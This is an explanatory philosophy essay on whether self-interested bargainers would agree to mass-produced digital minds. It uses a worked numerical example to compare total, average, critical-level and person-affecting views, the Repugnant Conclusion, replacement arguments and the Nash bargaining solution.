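# Would self-interested people, bargaining together, agree to a future of mass-produced digital minds?

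## The question and an example to test it on

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Such minds interest philosophers and economists largely because there could be so many of them. Software is easy to copy, so if some software had a life that could go well or badly for it, a society could add to its population roughly as fast as it could build computers. Those computers would need energy, materials and space, which the people already alive also want. A theory that ranks futures by total welfare can, on some assumptions, rank highest a future in which digital minds have completely replaced those people.

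One way to examine that ranking is to set moral theory aside for now and ask what people would agree to if each pursued only their own interest and none could impose a future on the rest. Would they reject mass-produced digital minds outright? If they would accept some, on what terms, and would those terms hold once the digital minds existed? Answering these questions requires a few definitions and, because much of the argument depends on quantities, a worked example.

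Welfare means how well a life goes for whoever lives it, and this report makes the substantial assumption that digital minds have it. The economist Robin Hanson, in an early article on the subject (Extropy, 1994), granted that some people would doubt whether a software model of a brain could feel anything. He answered that the model would have to act as if it felt, since it would act like the original brain, and that many people would therefore believe that it did. This predicts what people would believe but doesn't settle whether the model would feel anything. If the doubters are right, there is no digital welfare to trade against human welfare.

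### Emulation, uploading and copying

The easiest kind of digital mind to picture is an emulation, which is software that reproduces the working structure of a particular human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

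To make a brain emulation, researchers would record the activity of the living brain, map its wiring, and fit a computer model to both. Present mapping methods destroy the tissue. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section. Uploading means making an emulation of a living person. With these methods the person would have to die, but the term also covers hypothetical methods that would preserve the original brain.

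Uploading a brain doesn't require anyone to understand how it thinks. Hanson compared uploading to porting a program, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as he understands the language it is written in. Uploading would need only good enough models of the brain's small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and a record of how those parts connect and what state each is in.

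So far the work has partly succeeded, and only with very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of a roundworm that reproduce some of its behaviour and models of the whole fruit-fly brain that predict how certain circuits respond. Emulation of mice and humans remains at the proof-of-concept stage, and the largest piece of human brain mapped synapse by synapse is about one cubic millimetre. Nobody has uploaded even a fly, as Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after a wave of online videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put human emulation a few decades off.

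There may be other routes to a digital mind. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) considers emulations alongside the near successors of today's AI systems, which might also come to have interests. Which arrives first matters little for a bargain over the future, provided that the result has welfare and can be copied cheaply. Emulations are easier to reason about because nobody doubts that the person being emulated had welfare.

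A copy is another running instance of a digital mind. To make one, someone reads the state of an emulation and writes it to new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. For now, we can treat each copy as one more individual with a life to lead and hardware to pay for, and leave until later whether a person has reason to care about their copies as they care about themselves.

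Hanson argued that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, if someone paid for the production. Copies need no childhood, and a copied lawyer is a lawyer from the start. Bradley and Saad add that emulations and advanced AI systems would take vastly more computing to develop than to run, and that whoever had paid to develop one could profit by selling its services at scale.

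The cost of a single copy is much less certain. Hanson supposed that engineers could one day build mechanical computers at molecular scale, and calculated that an emulation might then fit in a body seven millimetres tall, think about 260 times faster than a human and draw some 16 watts. Billions of them could live and work in one high-rise building. The Allen Institute, considering present technology, expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre. The two estimates are for different stages of the technology, and early emulations might well cost more to keep than any human does. The worry about how many emulations there would be applies once the price has fallen.

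Hanson also worked out what would follow if nobody restrained copying. An emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether she has copies will agree to one if its wages would buy it a life worth living. If wages are well above that level, she will agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its hardware. She will keep copying as long as wages stay above her minimum. Even if most emulations refused to copy themselves, a few such lawyers, given loans, could bring wages in the trade down to near the lowest that any one of them would accept. Wages stop falling at subsistence, an income that just covers the cost of staying alive or, for a digital mind, of running, unless copies stop seeming worth making before then. Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell for both emulations and ordinary humans.

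In that story, the future results from many private deals. The lender gains, the copying lawyer loses nothing she cares about, and the other lawyers, who lose their livelihoods, have no say. Bargaining over a common future is different because the people who stand to lose can refuse.

### Bargaining from self-interest

In a bargain, several parties can all gain by agreeing on one outcome, but they may prefer different outcomes, and nothing takes effect until they agree. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Suppose two neighbours are haggling over the cost of a shared well. If the talks break down, both go on carrying water from the river, so neither will accept a deal that leaves them worse off than carrying water. If one neighbour lived beside the river, the terms would probably shift in that neighbour's favour, even though the well would cost the same.

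A bargainer is self-interested, in the strict sense the question requires, if they rank outcomes only by their own welfare. They feel no benevolence, envy or malice towards others, and are indifferent to any change that leaves their own welfare the same. Real people are not like this, and many would give something up for their grandchildren or for strangers. The assumption is useful because terms that would satisfy purely selfish people do not rely on anybody's goodwill.

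Existing people are those alive when the choice is made. Possible people are those who will exist only if the choice goes a certain way, such as a digital mind not yet created or a child not yet conceived. An emulation already running when the talks begin is an existing person and has as much to lose as anyone. In the basic case, though, all the existing people are human, and only they bargain, since possible people are not there to take part.

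### One hundred people and 15,000 units

The following example was invented for this report. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

There are 100 existing people, each with 100 units of resources, for a total of 10,000. A unit is a bundle of whatever keeps a life going, such as energy, materials and space. A person with *x* units has a welfare of √*x*, so more resources always help, but by less and less. With 100 units, a person has a welfare of 10, and reaching 20 takes 400 units. No life, human or digital, can run on less than 1 unit. A person with 1 unit has a welfare of 1, which stands for a life that is poor but still worth living. Anyone the others kill has a welfare of 0 from then on.

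The 100 people can obtain a further 5,000 units only if they create at least 2,900 digital minds to do the work. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives an idea of what this work might be: directing robots in mines and factories, designing better computers and solar panels, and eventually building spacecraft to reach resources beyond Earth. The threshold of 2,900 is arbitrary and was chosen only to make the square roots whole numbers.

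The shares of everyone alive can total at most 10,000 units when *m*, the number of digital minds, is below 2,900, and at most 15,000 when *m* is 2,900 or more. Each share must be at least 1 unit. Many divisions satisfy these rules, but four are enough to test most of the arguments.

| Outcome | Existing people | Digital minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digital minds | 100 people with 100 units each, welfare 10 | None | 1,000 |
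| Addition | 100 people with 121 units each, welfare 11 | 2,900 with 1 unit each, welfare 1 | 4,000 |
| Impoverishment | 100 people with 1 unit each, welfare 1 | 14,900 with 1 unit each, welfare 1 | 15,000 |
| Replacement | All dead, welfare 0 | 15,000 with 1 unit each, welfare 1 | 15,000 |

The digital minds bring in 5,000 units and use 2,900 of them to run. The remaining 2,100 go to the existing people, 21 to each, which raises each person from 100 units to 121 and from a welfare of 10 to 11. Their gain is modest, and the 2,900 digital minds whose work produces it live at the minimum.

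Impoverishment spreads the same 15,000 units as thinly as possible, so the 100 existing people survive as paupers in a population of 15,000. Replacement also kills those 100 people, which frees 100 units for 100 more digital minds. The totals are equal because the example assumes that a human and a digital mind need the same minimum. If a digital mind needed less than a human, as Hanson's miniature emulations would, replacement could have the larger total.

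If the talks fail, the outcome is the first row of the table, which is called the disagreement point. Nobody creates any digital minds, and each person keeps 100 units and a welfare of 10. This assumes that no one can start copying without everyone else's consent, and Hanson's contract lawyer is a reason to doubt that. If anyone with a computer and a loan can copy freely, wages could fall towards subsistence without an agreement, and people facing that would settle for much less than people who can fall back on 100 units.

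The example is also crude in assuming that all people are alike, that welfare depends only on one's own resources, and that a single formula fits both humans and digital minds. Karnofsky suggests that digital people in control of their own surroundings could be free of hunger, disease and pain, and need little besides the computing that runs them. In that case, 1 unit might give a digital mind a far better life than the square root implies. He also points out that whoever controlled a digital person's surroundings could have almost unlimited power over that person, and under a cruel controller welfare might fall well below zero. The example favours the defenders of mass-produced digital minds by making every life created worth living.

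### Agreement, durability and value

Whether people would agree to a future, whether their agreement would last, and whether the result would be good are separate questions. For example, a deal between two landowners over the use of a river can suit them both and last for generations while ruining the tenants downstream.

Self-interested bargainers decide whether to agree to an outcome by comparing their own welfare in it with the 10 they have if the talks fail. They ignore the last column of the table, which is the only column that matters to someone who judges outcomes by adding up welfare.

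The agreement may not last. The 100 humans settle the terms for adding digital minds among themselves, but once they have carried them out, they share the world with 2,900 digital minds, 29 for each human. These minds never consented to living on 1 unit each, and the extra resources depend on their work. The humans may also reconsider, since any of them could profit by making more digital minds than the terms allow.

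Whether this future would be good is a separate question. The answer depends partly on the welfare of the digital minds, since their lives can go well or badly, but self-interested human bargainers give that welfare no weight. They might therefore refuse a future that is better overall because they would lose too much, or accept one that treats the digital minds unjustly because they would benefit from it. Anyone who treats their agreement as evidence about what is good has to explain why, since the bargainers were not trying to find that out.

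## Why adding up welfare can favour replacing existing people

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, regardless of whose welfare it is. On that view, impoverishment and replacement are tied for best of the four outcomes.

The tie breaks in favour of replacement if a digital mind needs only half a unit to reach a welfare of 1, while a human still needs a whole unit. Replacement would then give 30,000 minds and a total welfare of 30,000. Under impoverishment, keeping the 100 humans alive would take 100 units, enough to run 200 digital minds, so the total would be 29,900. If total welfare is all that counts, a gain of about a third of one per cent justifies killing 100 people.

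### The argument and its premises

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes a general version of the argument that Dale Jamieson described in 1984. A utilitarian, on this version, has no ground for objecting if someone painlessly kills the whole living population and equally happy new people take its place. Applied to digital minds, the argument combines the claim that the greatest sum is best with four premises:

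1. Welfare has a common scale, so that one can add it up across individuals.
2. Welfare in a new life counts for as much as welfare in a life already under way.
3. Resources are limited, so keeping some individuals alive means not creating others.
4. Digital minds get more welfare from a given amount of resources than existing people do.

It follows that whoever controls the resources should move them from existing people to digital minds as long as each transfer raises total welfare, even if the transfer kills someone.

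The argument for replacement depends mostly on treating new and existing lives alike. If a person with a welfare of 10 dies painlessly and a new person with a welfare of 10 appears, the total stays the same. Anyone who thinks that a birth cannot make up for a death will reject the argument, however much replacement would raise the total.

Scarcity matters because without it, new people could be created without killing existing ones. A total utilitarian who could create a happy person and also spare an existing happy person would do both, since two happy people have more total welfare than one. Killing existing people increases total welfare only if they are using something the new people need or otherwise obstruct them.

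Digital minds can yield more total welfare simply because resources are spread more thinly among them. The same square-root formula applies to humans and digital minds, but a person with 100 units of resources gets only about 0.05 of welfare from the last one (10 minus √99), while that unit could give a new digital mind a welfare of 1, twenty times as much. Adding up welfare therefore favours impoverishing the humans. It favours killing them as well only if digital minds have some further advantage, such as being able to run on half a unit.

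### Armstrong's objection and Shulman's reply

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used the argument as an objection to total utilitarianism. He wrote that a total utilitarian must think it a duty to kill a billion people if that allows the creation of a billion and one similar people. Since grief lowers the total, it would be better to kill whole families and communities so that nobody is left to mourn. Armstrong found this repellent and thought the theory would need very strong support to overcome that reaction. He considered the usual arguments for the theory weak, but did not claim that his repulsion refuted it.

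He also gave a real-world example. If people in rich countries are only slightly happier than people in poor ones but consume far more, a total utilitarian should wish that someone could kill most of the rich, apart from farmers, scientists and the people who support their work, and let the poor multiply. Carl Shulman replied that this was badly wrong about the facts, because people in rich countries speed up technological progress by demanding better products and paying taxes, and this progress affects the welfare of the poor and of later generations much more than rich people's consumption does. He added that farmers and scientists depend on thousands of products that everyone else makes. Armstrong granted that most of the economy might count as support staff, but still thought that killing the heaviest consumers could raise total welfare.

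Shulman's reply works for present-day economies because the people it concerns produce more than they use up. It is weaker when digital minds can do the same work. In the example, digital labour produces the extra 5,000 units, and nothing in the rules makes human labour necessary. Shulman later took this view himself, writing with Bostrom in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that once very efficient digital minds exist, a simple utilitarian view implies that humanity should give them everything and perish, unless humans are still useful.

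Armstrong also objected to adding up welfare at all. If a set of numbers describes what a person prefers, the same numbers multiplied by a billion describe it equally well, so we cannot tell from preferences alone how much one person's welfare counts against another's. This problem is hidden in the example because the same formula is used for everybody. If the proper scale counted human welfare thirteen times as heavily, addition would come first with 17,200, followed by impoverishment with 16,200, replacement with 15,000 and no digital minds with 13,000. To defend the original ranking, a total utilitarian needs an independent account of what welfare is, such as the intensity of pleasant experience, and a way to compare it between a human and a machine.

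Some people accept replacement but reject the killing. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea that artificial successors might be desirable to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once artificial beings could live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently. It proposes doing this without force or suicide, by raising artificial children in place of natural ones or by letting each human generation be smaller than the last. In the example, the 100 people would live out their lives with 100 units each, and digital minds would inherit the 10,000 units.

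Shiller relies on the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from them. That condition rules out both impoverishment and replacement as the table defines them. His argument still shows that someone can object to the killing without objecting to the end of humanity, or vice versa.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

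Impoverishment resembles a problem in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Derek Parfit called it the Repugnant Conclusion. In his 1984 formulation, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, some far larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Total utilitarians reach this conclusion because they rank outcomes by total welfare, and enough lives at a welfare of 1 will outweigh any given number at 10.

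One can also reach this conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out a step-by-step argument, which the example can illustrate. Going from no digital minds to addition makes the existing people better off and adds 2,900 lives worth living, so it is hard to call the change worse. Sharing the 15,000 units equally among all 3,000 individuals then gives each 5 units and a welfare of 2.24. Compared with addition, this raises total welfare from 4,000 to about 6,700, raises the average from 1.33 to 2.24, and removes the inequality. If equal shares are better than addition, and addition is no worse than the starting point, then equal shares are better than the starting point, even though the welfare of each of the original 100 people has fallen from 10 to 2.24. Further rounds of adding and sharing lead towards a vast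 population with lives barely worth living.

Armstrong suggested a way to stop the argument partway. Someone might think it would be right to share with a poorer population if one already existed, and oppose creating one for that reason. This view makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about, which many philosophers dislike, but it is consistent.

In another post, *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, Armstrong pointed out that people can accept the Repugnant Conclusion without wanting to fill the world with poor lives. His example was a theory that multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of the population. With natural logarithms, the 100 people at a welfare of 10 score about 46, and 15,000 individuals at a welfare of 1 score about 9.6. A population at a welfare of 1 would have to exceed 100 to the power of 10, or a hundred billion billion,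 to score higher than the original 100 people. Some huge population is therefore better on this theory, as Parfit's formulation requires, but 15,000 units could not support it.

Replacement involves killing the existing people, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion only compares populations. In that comparison, the happy people might never have existed, or they might live on in poverty. Replacement also doesn't require huge numbers or poor lives. A comment under Armstrong's post noted that the problem already arises when one person dies and another takes their place, so denying that many poor lives can outweigh a few excellent ones is not enough to avoid it.

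Another comment described a version without a killer, in which lightning kills someone and a new person with a somewhat better life pops out of a rock. The commenter still thought that something bad had happened overall. Someone replied that most total utilitarians would agree, because the victim leaves behind family, friends and unfinished work. That explains the reaction in ordinary cases, but not why someone might feel the same about the death of a hermit.

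### Why a digital mind might get more from each unit

Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than any human can. Robert Nozick imagined such beings in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. He called them utility monsters, and they gained more from other people's sacrifices than those people lost. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries in so many ways that at least one is likely to be feasible.

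Once one digital mind is good at turning resources into welfare, fast copying can soon produce as many like it as the resources allow, though it doesn't make any single mind better at this. Copying also makes it easy to delete an outdated mind and run a newer one on the same hardware, which might make many digital lives very short. Anyone who thinks an early death is bad in itself should deduct something from the total for each of these short lives.

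The energy needed to sustain each mind bears more directly on the argument. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life. This advantage matters on almost any theory that gives digital minds moral standing and takes resource use into account.

A single digital mind could make good use of a large fortune by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and so live through thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. The hardware required would grow roughly in proportion to speed until the technology neared its limits. In the example, giving a human 100 units instead of 1 raises their welfare only from 1 to 10. A digital mind that used 100 units to run 100 times as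 fast could fit 100 times as much life into the same period and reach a welfare of 100. In principle, a total utilitarian might then favour a few very fast minds over a crowd of slow ones.

Pleasure is a more speculative route. Human pleasures fade with repetition and depend on appetites such as hunger. Shulman and Bostrom also give an evolutionary reason to think that the worst human pains are more intense than the best pleasures. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, while no single meal can gain it nearly as much, so natural selection favoured extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance, and might build minds capable of pleasures that no human brain can have.

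If welfare consists in getting what one wants, engineers could also build minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers say that such unreasonable desires do not count towards welfare. Shulman and Bostrom answer that engineers could instead give digital minds familiar desires, such as for friendship and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. This answer is more persuasive than the star example, because a mind whose welfare depends only on there being fourteen stars looks more like a counterexample to a simple desire theory than like a very fortunate being.

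Human-sized minds are also not obviously the most efficient at producing welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds use as they get larger, the greatest total comes from enormous numbers of tiny minds, whereas if it grows faster, the greatest total comes from a few giant ones. In either case, a total utilitarian would have little reason to stop at emulations, which are modelled on human minds and could be replaced in turn.

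### Four ways to value the four outcomes

*Population Ethics*, an online introduction, surveys the main rivals to total utilitarianism. Average utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the highest average welfare across everyone who ever lives. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some set level, which can be higher than the point at which life becomes worth living. The table below sets the level at 2, so each life contributes its welfare minus 2. On person-affecting views, as Thornley defines them, how much someone's welfare matters depends on their status, such as whether they exist now or would exist regardless of what anyone chose. The table uses a strict version that counts only gains and losses to existing people.

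The figures count welfare from the moment of choice onwards, and people who die in the replacement are included with a welfare of 0. The last column covers a smaller case, in which someone kills one of the 100 people and replaces them with one newcomer. It gives the welfare the newcomer would need for this to be an improvement.

| View | No digital minds | Addition | Impoverishment | Replacement | Newcomer's welfare in a one-for-one exchange |
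|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | Above 10 |
| Average | 10 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.99 | Above 20 |
| Critical level of 2 | 800 | −2,000 | −15,000 | −15,200 | Above 12 |
| Strict person-affecting | 0 | +100 | −900 | −1,000 | No level is enough |

Average utilitarians would leave things as they are, since every digital mind in the example has a welfare far below 10. That conclusion depends on the digital minds being poor. If 900 digital minds could each have a welfare of 12, and there were resources for them, killing the 100 humans to make room would raise the average to 10.8, even with the dead included. If the dead were left out, killing anyone whose welfare was below average would raise the average at once. Average utilitarianism also gives strange results when life is terrible. In a world where everyone had a welfare of −10, it would count creating someone with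 a welfare of −9 as an improvement.

With the critical level at 2, all three outcomes with digital minds are worse than having none. If the level were exactly 1, the digital minds would not affect the total, and addition would come out best because it benefits the humans. Addition stops being an improvement once the level passes about 1.03. If a digital mind could reach a welfare of 3 on 1 unit, replacement would score 14,800, against 800 for no digital minds, so the view rules out replacing existing people only when the new minds' lives fall below the level. Parfit (2016) observes that people who hold critical-level views still accept a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives in the large population are somewhat better.

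Elliott Thornley argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that these views cannot avoid certain repugnant and "sadistic" conclusions. With the critical level at 2, adding eight people at a welfare of 1 lowers the score by 8, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by 7. The view therefore favours creating one miserable person over creating eight people whose lives are worth living.

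Only the strict person-affecting views in the table rank addition first. They fit the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". But they give no weight to the welfare of the 2,900 digital minds, even if those minds would be in agony. Some philosophers therefore adopt an asymmetric version, on which there is strong reason not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a strict view gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations, which most of its potential supporters would find hard to accept.

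The protection also weakens once the digital minds exist, because they are then individuals whom a decision can help or harm, and a person-affecting view counts them like anyone else. At that point, adding up gains and losses to everyone alive would favour giving all 3,000 individuals 5 units each. Each human's welfare would fall by 8.76 and each digital mind's would rise by 1.24, but there are 29 digital minds for every human.

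### Replies from utilitarians

Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has written enthusiastically about a universe full of blissful robots and about humans stepping down to make way for their successors. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not written that way about killing humans to get there. Knutsson replies that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots an attacker. Greater happiness in new beings does not seem to him enough to justify killing.

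Utilitarians more often answer that killing has bad side effects. If the authorities replaced unhappy people with happier ones, everyone else would live in fear or pretend to be happy. Armstrong responded that total utilitarians would then have reason to reshape society so that replacement did less harm. The argument from side effects is even weaker if everybody dies at once, since nobody would be left to be afraid.

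A more careful utilitarian distinguishes what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. On this view, people who calculate the benefits of each killing will make terrible mistakes, so they do better to follow a firm rule against killing and become people who would not consider it. Knutsson has three objections. First, the rule does not change what makes an act right, so killing everyone would still be right by the theory's standard if it produced the greatest sum of welfare. Second, the best rules may differ between people, and it might be best for a president or the head of a company to be prepared to kill when an enormous amount of welfare is at stake. Third, utilitarians who follow rules in daily life usually allow for calculation in exceptional cases, and replacing humanity would be a highly exceptional case.

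Replacement may also be unlikely ever to be the best available act, a possibility Knutsson takes seriously. Utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with everyone else, and someone who released an AI system to kill and replace humanity might fail and cause vast suffering instead of the hoped-for welfare. He thinks it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach would serve total utilitarians better, but he does not rule out that someone could one day be confident enough for the calculation to favour killing.

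Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, against the charge that its followers should destroy the world if they could. He argues that traditional utilitarians face an equally serious charge and that their replies work no better for them than for negative utilitarians. Although he does not try to show that every reply fails, his objections to the rule against killing are strong because they hold even if the rule works perfectly in practice.

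Measuring welfare over whole lives, so that a life cut short counts as a worse life, doesn't change the ranking for a total utilitarian who simply adds up moments, because what the 100 people have already enjoyed adds the same amount to every outcome. A total utilitarian could say instead that the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together, so that death also spoils plans and hopes that go back years. But this extra loss would have to exceed 140 per person, fourteen times the welfare each of them has left, to rank replacement below a world without digital minds. In the original example, any extra loss at all would rank replacement below impoverishment, which would keep the 100 people alive at a welfare of 1.

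Whether a life is new or continued matters more on a critical-level view. Thornley describes a choice between creating Tut*, who will have a good life and might or might not be the dead Tut living on, and creating Bukayo, a new person whose life will be slightly better. A total utilitarian prefers Bukayo. On a critical-level view, it is better to create Tut* if Tut's life would resume, and Bukayo if it wouldn't. A new life has to exceed the critical level and a continued life already has, which is why the newcomer in the table needs more than 12 to replace someone with 10. This protection for existing people therefore depends on when one life ends and another begins, which copying makes hard to settle.

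A utilitarian might also be unsure that utilitarianism is true. Some people think total utilitarianism should guide the choice even then, because the amount of welfare at stake grows with the population while the stakes on other theories do not. Armstrong answered that different theories have no common scale either. He suggested scoring each theory's worst attainable outcome as 0 and its best as 1, then weighting the scores by how plausible each theory seems. For someone torn between total and average utilitarianism, whichever theory seems more plausible then determines the choice among the example's four outcomes.

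Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would find this nearly as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the future so much richer than the present. The example has too few resources for this compromise. Leaving each human 100 units would leave 5,000 for digital minds and give a total welfare of 6,000, less than half of what replacement offers. The humans' 10,000 units would be 0.01 per cent of the whole only if there were 100 million units. At that level of wealth, even a slight doubt about total utilitarianism would justify letting existing people keep what they have, but a total utilitarian with no doubts would still want to give the last 0.01 per cent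 to the super-beneficiaries.

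## What existing people would refuse when each bargains for himself

A total utilitarian who controlled all the resources could replace existing people with digital minds without asking anyone. But if everyone has to agree, she must persuade the people she wants to replace. Higher total welfare gives them no reason to agree if they care only about themselves.

The argument that they would refuse has four premises:

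1. Only existing people take part in the bargain.
2. Each of them ranks outcomes by their own welfare alone.
3. Each of them can refuse any proposal and still get the welfare they have at the disagreement point.
4. Replacement and impoverishment would leave existing people below that point.

The first three premises imply that no agreement leaves an existing person below their disagreement point, since that person would do better by refusing. Together with the fourth, they imply that the bargainers refuse both replacement and impoverishment. In the example, a person who refuses keeps a welfare of 10, but would have 0 under replacement and 1 under impoverishment. Making the digital minds more numerous or better off doesn't change this result. If replacement produced 15 billion digital minds with a welfare of 1,000 each, the 100 people would still be comparing 0 with 10.

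The argument leaves room for digital minds, because each existing person gets 11 under addition. It also gives the bargainers no reason to care what the rest of the future is like. *Saving the drowning child is not a self-sacrifice* (2012), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, considers futures in which unconscious creatures dominate or fruitless competition wastes most resources. A utilitarian would think these futures terrible, but self-interested people might accept them if a small share of the resources gave people alive today very long and happy lives.

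### Why selfish people sometimes act like total utilitarians

A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post against total utilitarianism predicted that agents who follow timeless decision theory would similarly refuse. In this theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents. Two selfish agents who know they share the procedure can therefore cooperate without anyone enforcing the deal.

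Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case shows why this matters for bargaining. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Once in town, a selfish man gains nothing by paying, so a driver who can read his character leaves him there in the desert. Supporters of timeless decision theory hold that a man who followed it would pay, and would therefore get the lift.

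The commenter expected a population of such agents, with "mostly-selfish preferences", to act in ways that "closely resemble total utilitarianism for a fixed population", but to oppose "the adding of people at the subsistence level followed by major redistribution". The commenter offered this only as an impression, and declined to predict what agents would do under updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Such an agent might have to set aside the knowledge that it exists.

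The claim about fixed populations is right when people face a risk and nobody knows whom it will hit. *Saving the drowning child is not a self-sacrifice* compares many moral duties to fire insurance, which people buy for their own benefit even though most will pay in more than they get back. Suppose a fire will leave ten of the 100 people with only 1 unit each, and nobody knows which ten. Without insurance, each person has a 90% chance of a welfare of 10 and a 10% chance of a welfare of 1, so their expected welfare is 9.1. If they agree to share whatever survives the fire, each will have 90.1 units and a welfare of 9.49. Every selfish person therefore prefers to share, and sharing also raises total welfare from 910 to 949.

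Selfish people may even agree to a rule that will kill one of them. *The Invisible Nation*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a society where every day a runaway trolley heads towards ten people, and the driver can divert it onto a track with one person. Eleven people who don't yet know where they will be standing each have a 91 per cent chance of survival if the driver diverts the trolley and a 9 per cent chance if she doesn't. All eleven would sign a pact asking her to divert it. So the bargainers in the main example refuse replacement because it kills every one of them and benefits only those outside the bargain, not because they object to all deadly agreements.

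The resemblance to utilitarianism weakens once people know more about their own position. If everybody knew which ten houses would burn, the other 90 people would refuse to share because sharing would lower their welfare from 10 to 9.49, even though it would still raise total welfare.

It also weakens when the people who need help are outside the group. *Saving the drowning child is not a self-sacrifice* discusses Americans who register as bone marrow donors. Registering had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to a life saved, and the best charities in poor countries could save many times more lives per dollar. But Americans as a group expect to gain far more from a well-stocked donor register than they lose by joining it. An American who knows that she was not born in a poor country gets no such benefit from preventing malaria there.

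Even inside the group, some people may have nothing to offer. *The Invisible Nation* describes bullies whose victims can't hurt them back. If bullying hurts the victims more than it pleases the bullies, the two sides can make a deal in which, for example, the victims fix the bullies' computers in exchange for peace. Victims with no money and no useful skills may get no such deal. Digital minds that nobody has yet created are in an even weaker position, because they can't make an offer at all.

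When the population can grow, bargaining and maximizing total welfare lead to opposite choices. Creating 2,900 digital minds and then sharing everything equally, as in the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, raises total welfare but leaves each human at 2.24 instead of 10. People who foresee the sharing will oppose creating the digital minds unless they can prevent the sharing, as the commenter predicted.

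Economists might reply that when gains exceed losses, the winners can compensate the losers and everyone can be better off. After equal sharing, the digital minds could in principle restore every human to 100 units and still have 5,000 units left, about 1.7 each. But doing so would undo most of the redistribution and lead back to a version of addition. With impoverishment, compensation isn't possible, because supporting 14,900 digital minds on 1 unit each and 100 humans on 100 units each would take 24,900 units, and there are only 15,000.

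### The Nash bargaining solution

Refusal rules some agreements out but does not choose among the rest. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose. Write *u*ᵢ for person *i*'s welfare under an agreement and *d*ᵢ for their welfare at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

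among those that leave nobody below their disagreement point. The restriction is essential. Under impoverishment each of the 100 people loses 9, and because an even number of negative numbers has a positive product, multiplying all these losses together would give an enormous positive score.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions. No other agreement should be better for everyone than the one chosen. People in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options that would not have been chosen should not change the result. The result should also not depend on the scale used to measure each person's welfare.

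The condition about scale answers part of Armstrong's complaint that preferences alone don't fix a common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by a billion could change which outcome has the greatest sum, but it multiplies every Nash product by the same billion, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

Under addition, the existing people share 12,100 units equally, the most the digital minds can leave them. Each person gains 1, so the product of their gains is also 1. If 50 people instead took 132 units each and the other 50 took 110, the first 50 would gain about 1.49 each and the others about 0.49, and the product would drop to roughly one ten-millionth. Equal shares give the largest product of any division, so the Nash solution is addition.

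Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another bargaining rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The two rules can give different results, but both give 121 units each here because the 100 people are all alike. The argument for refusal does not depend on which rule is used, since both keep everyone at or above the disagreement point.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

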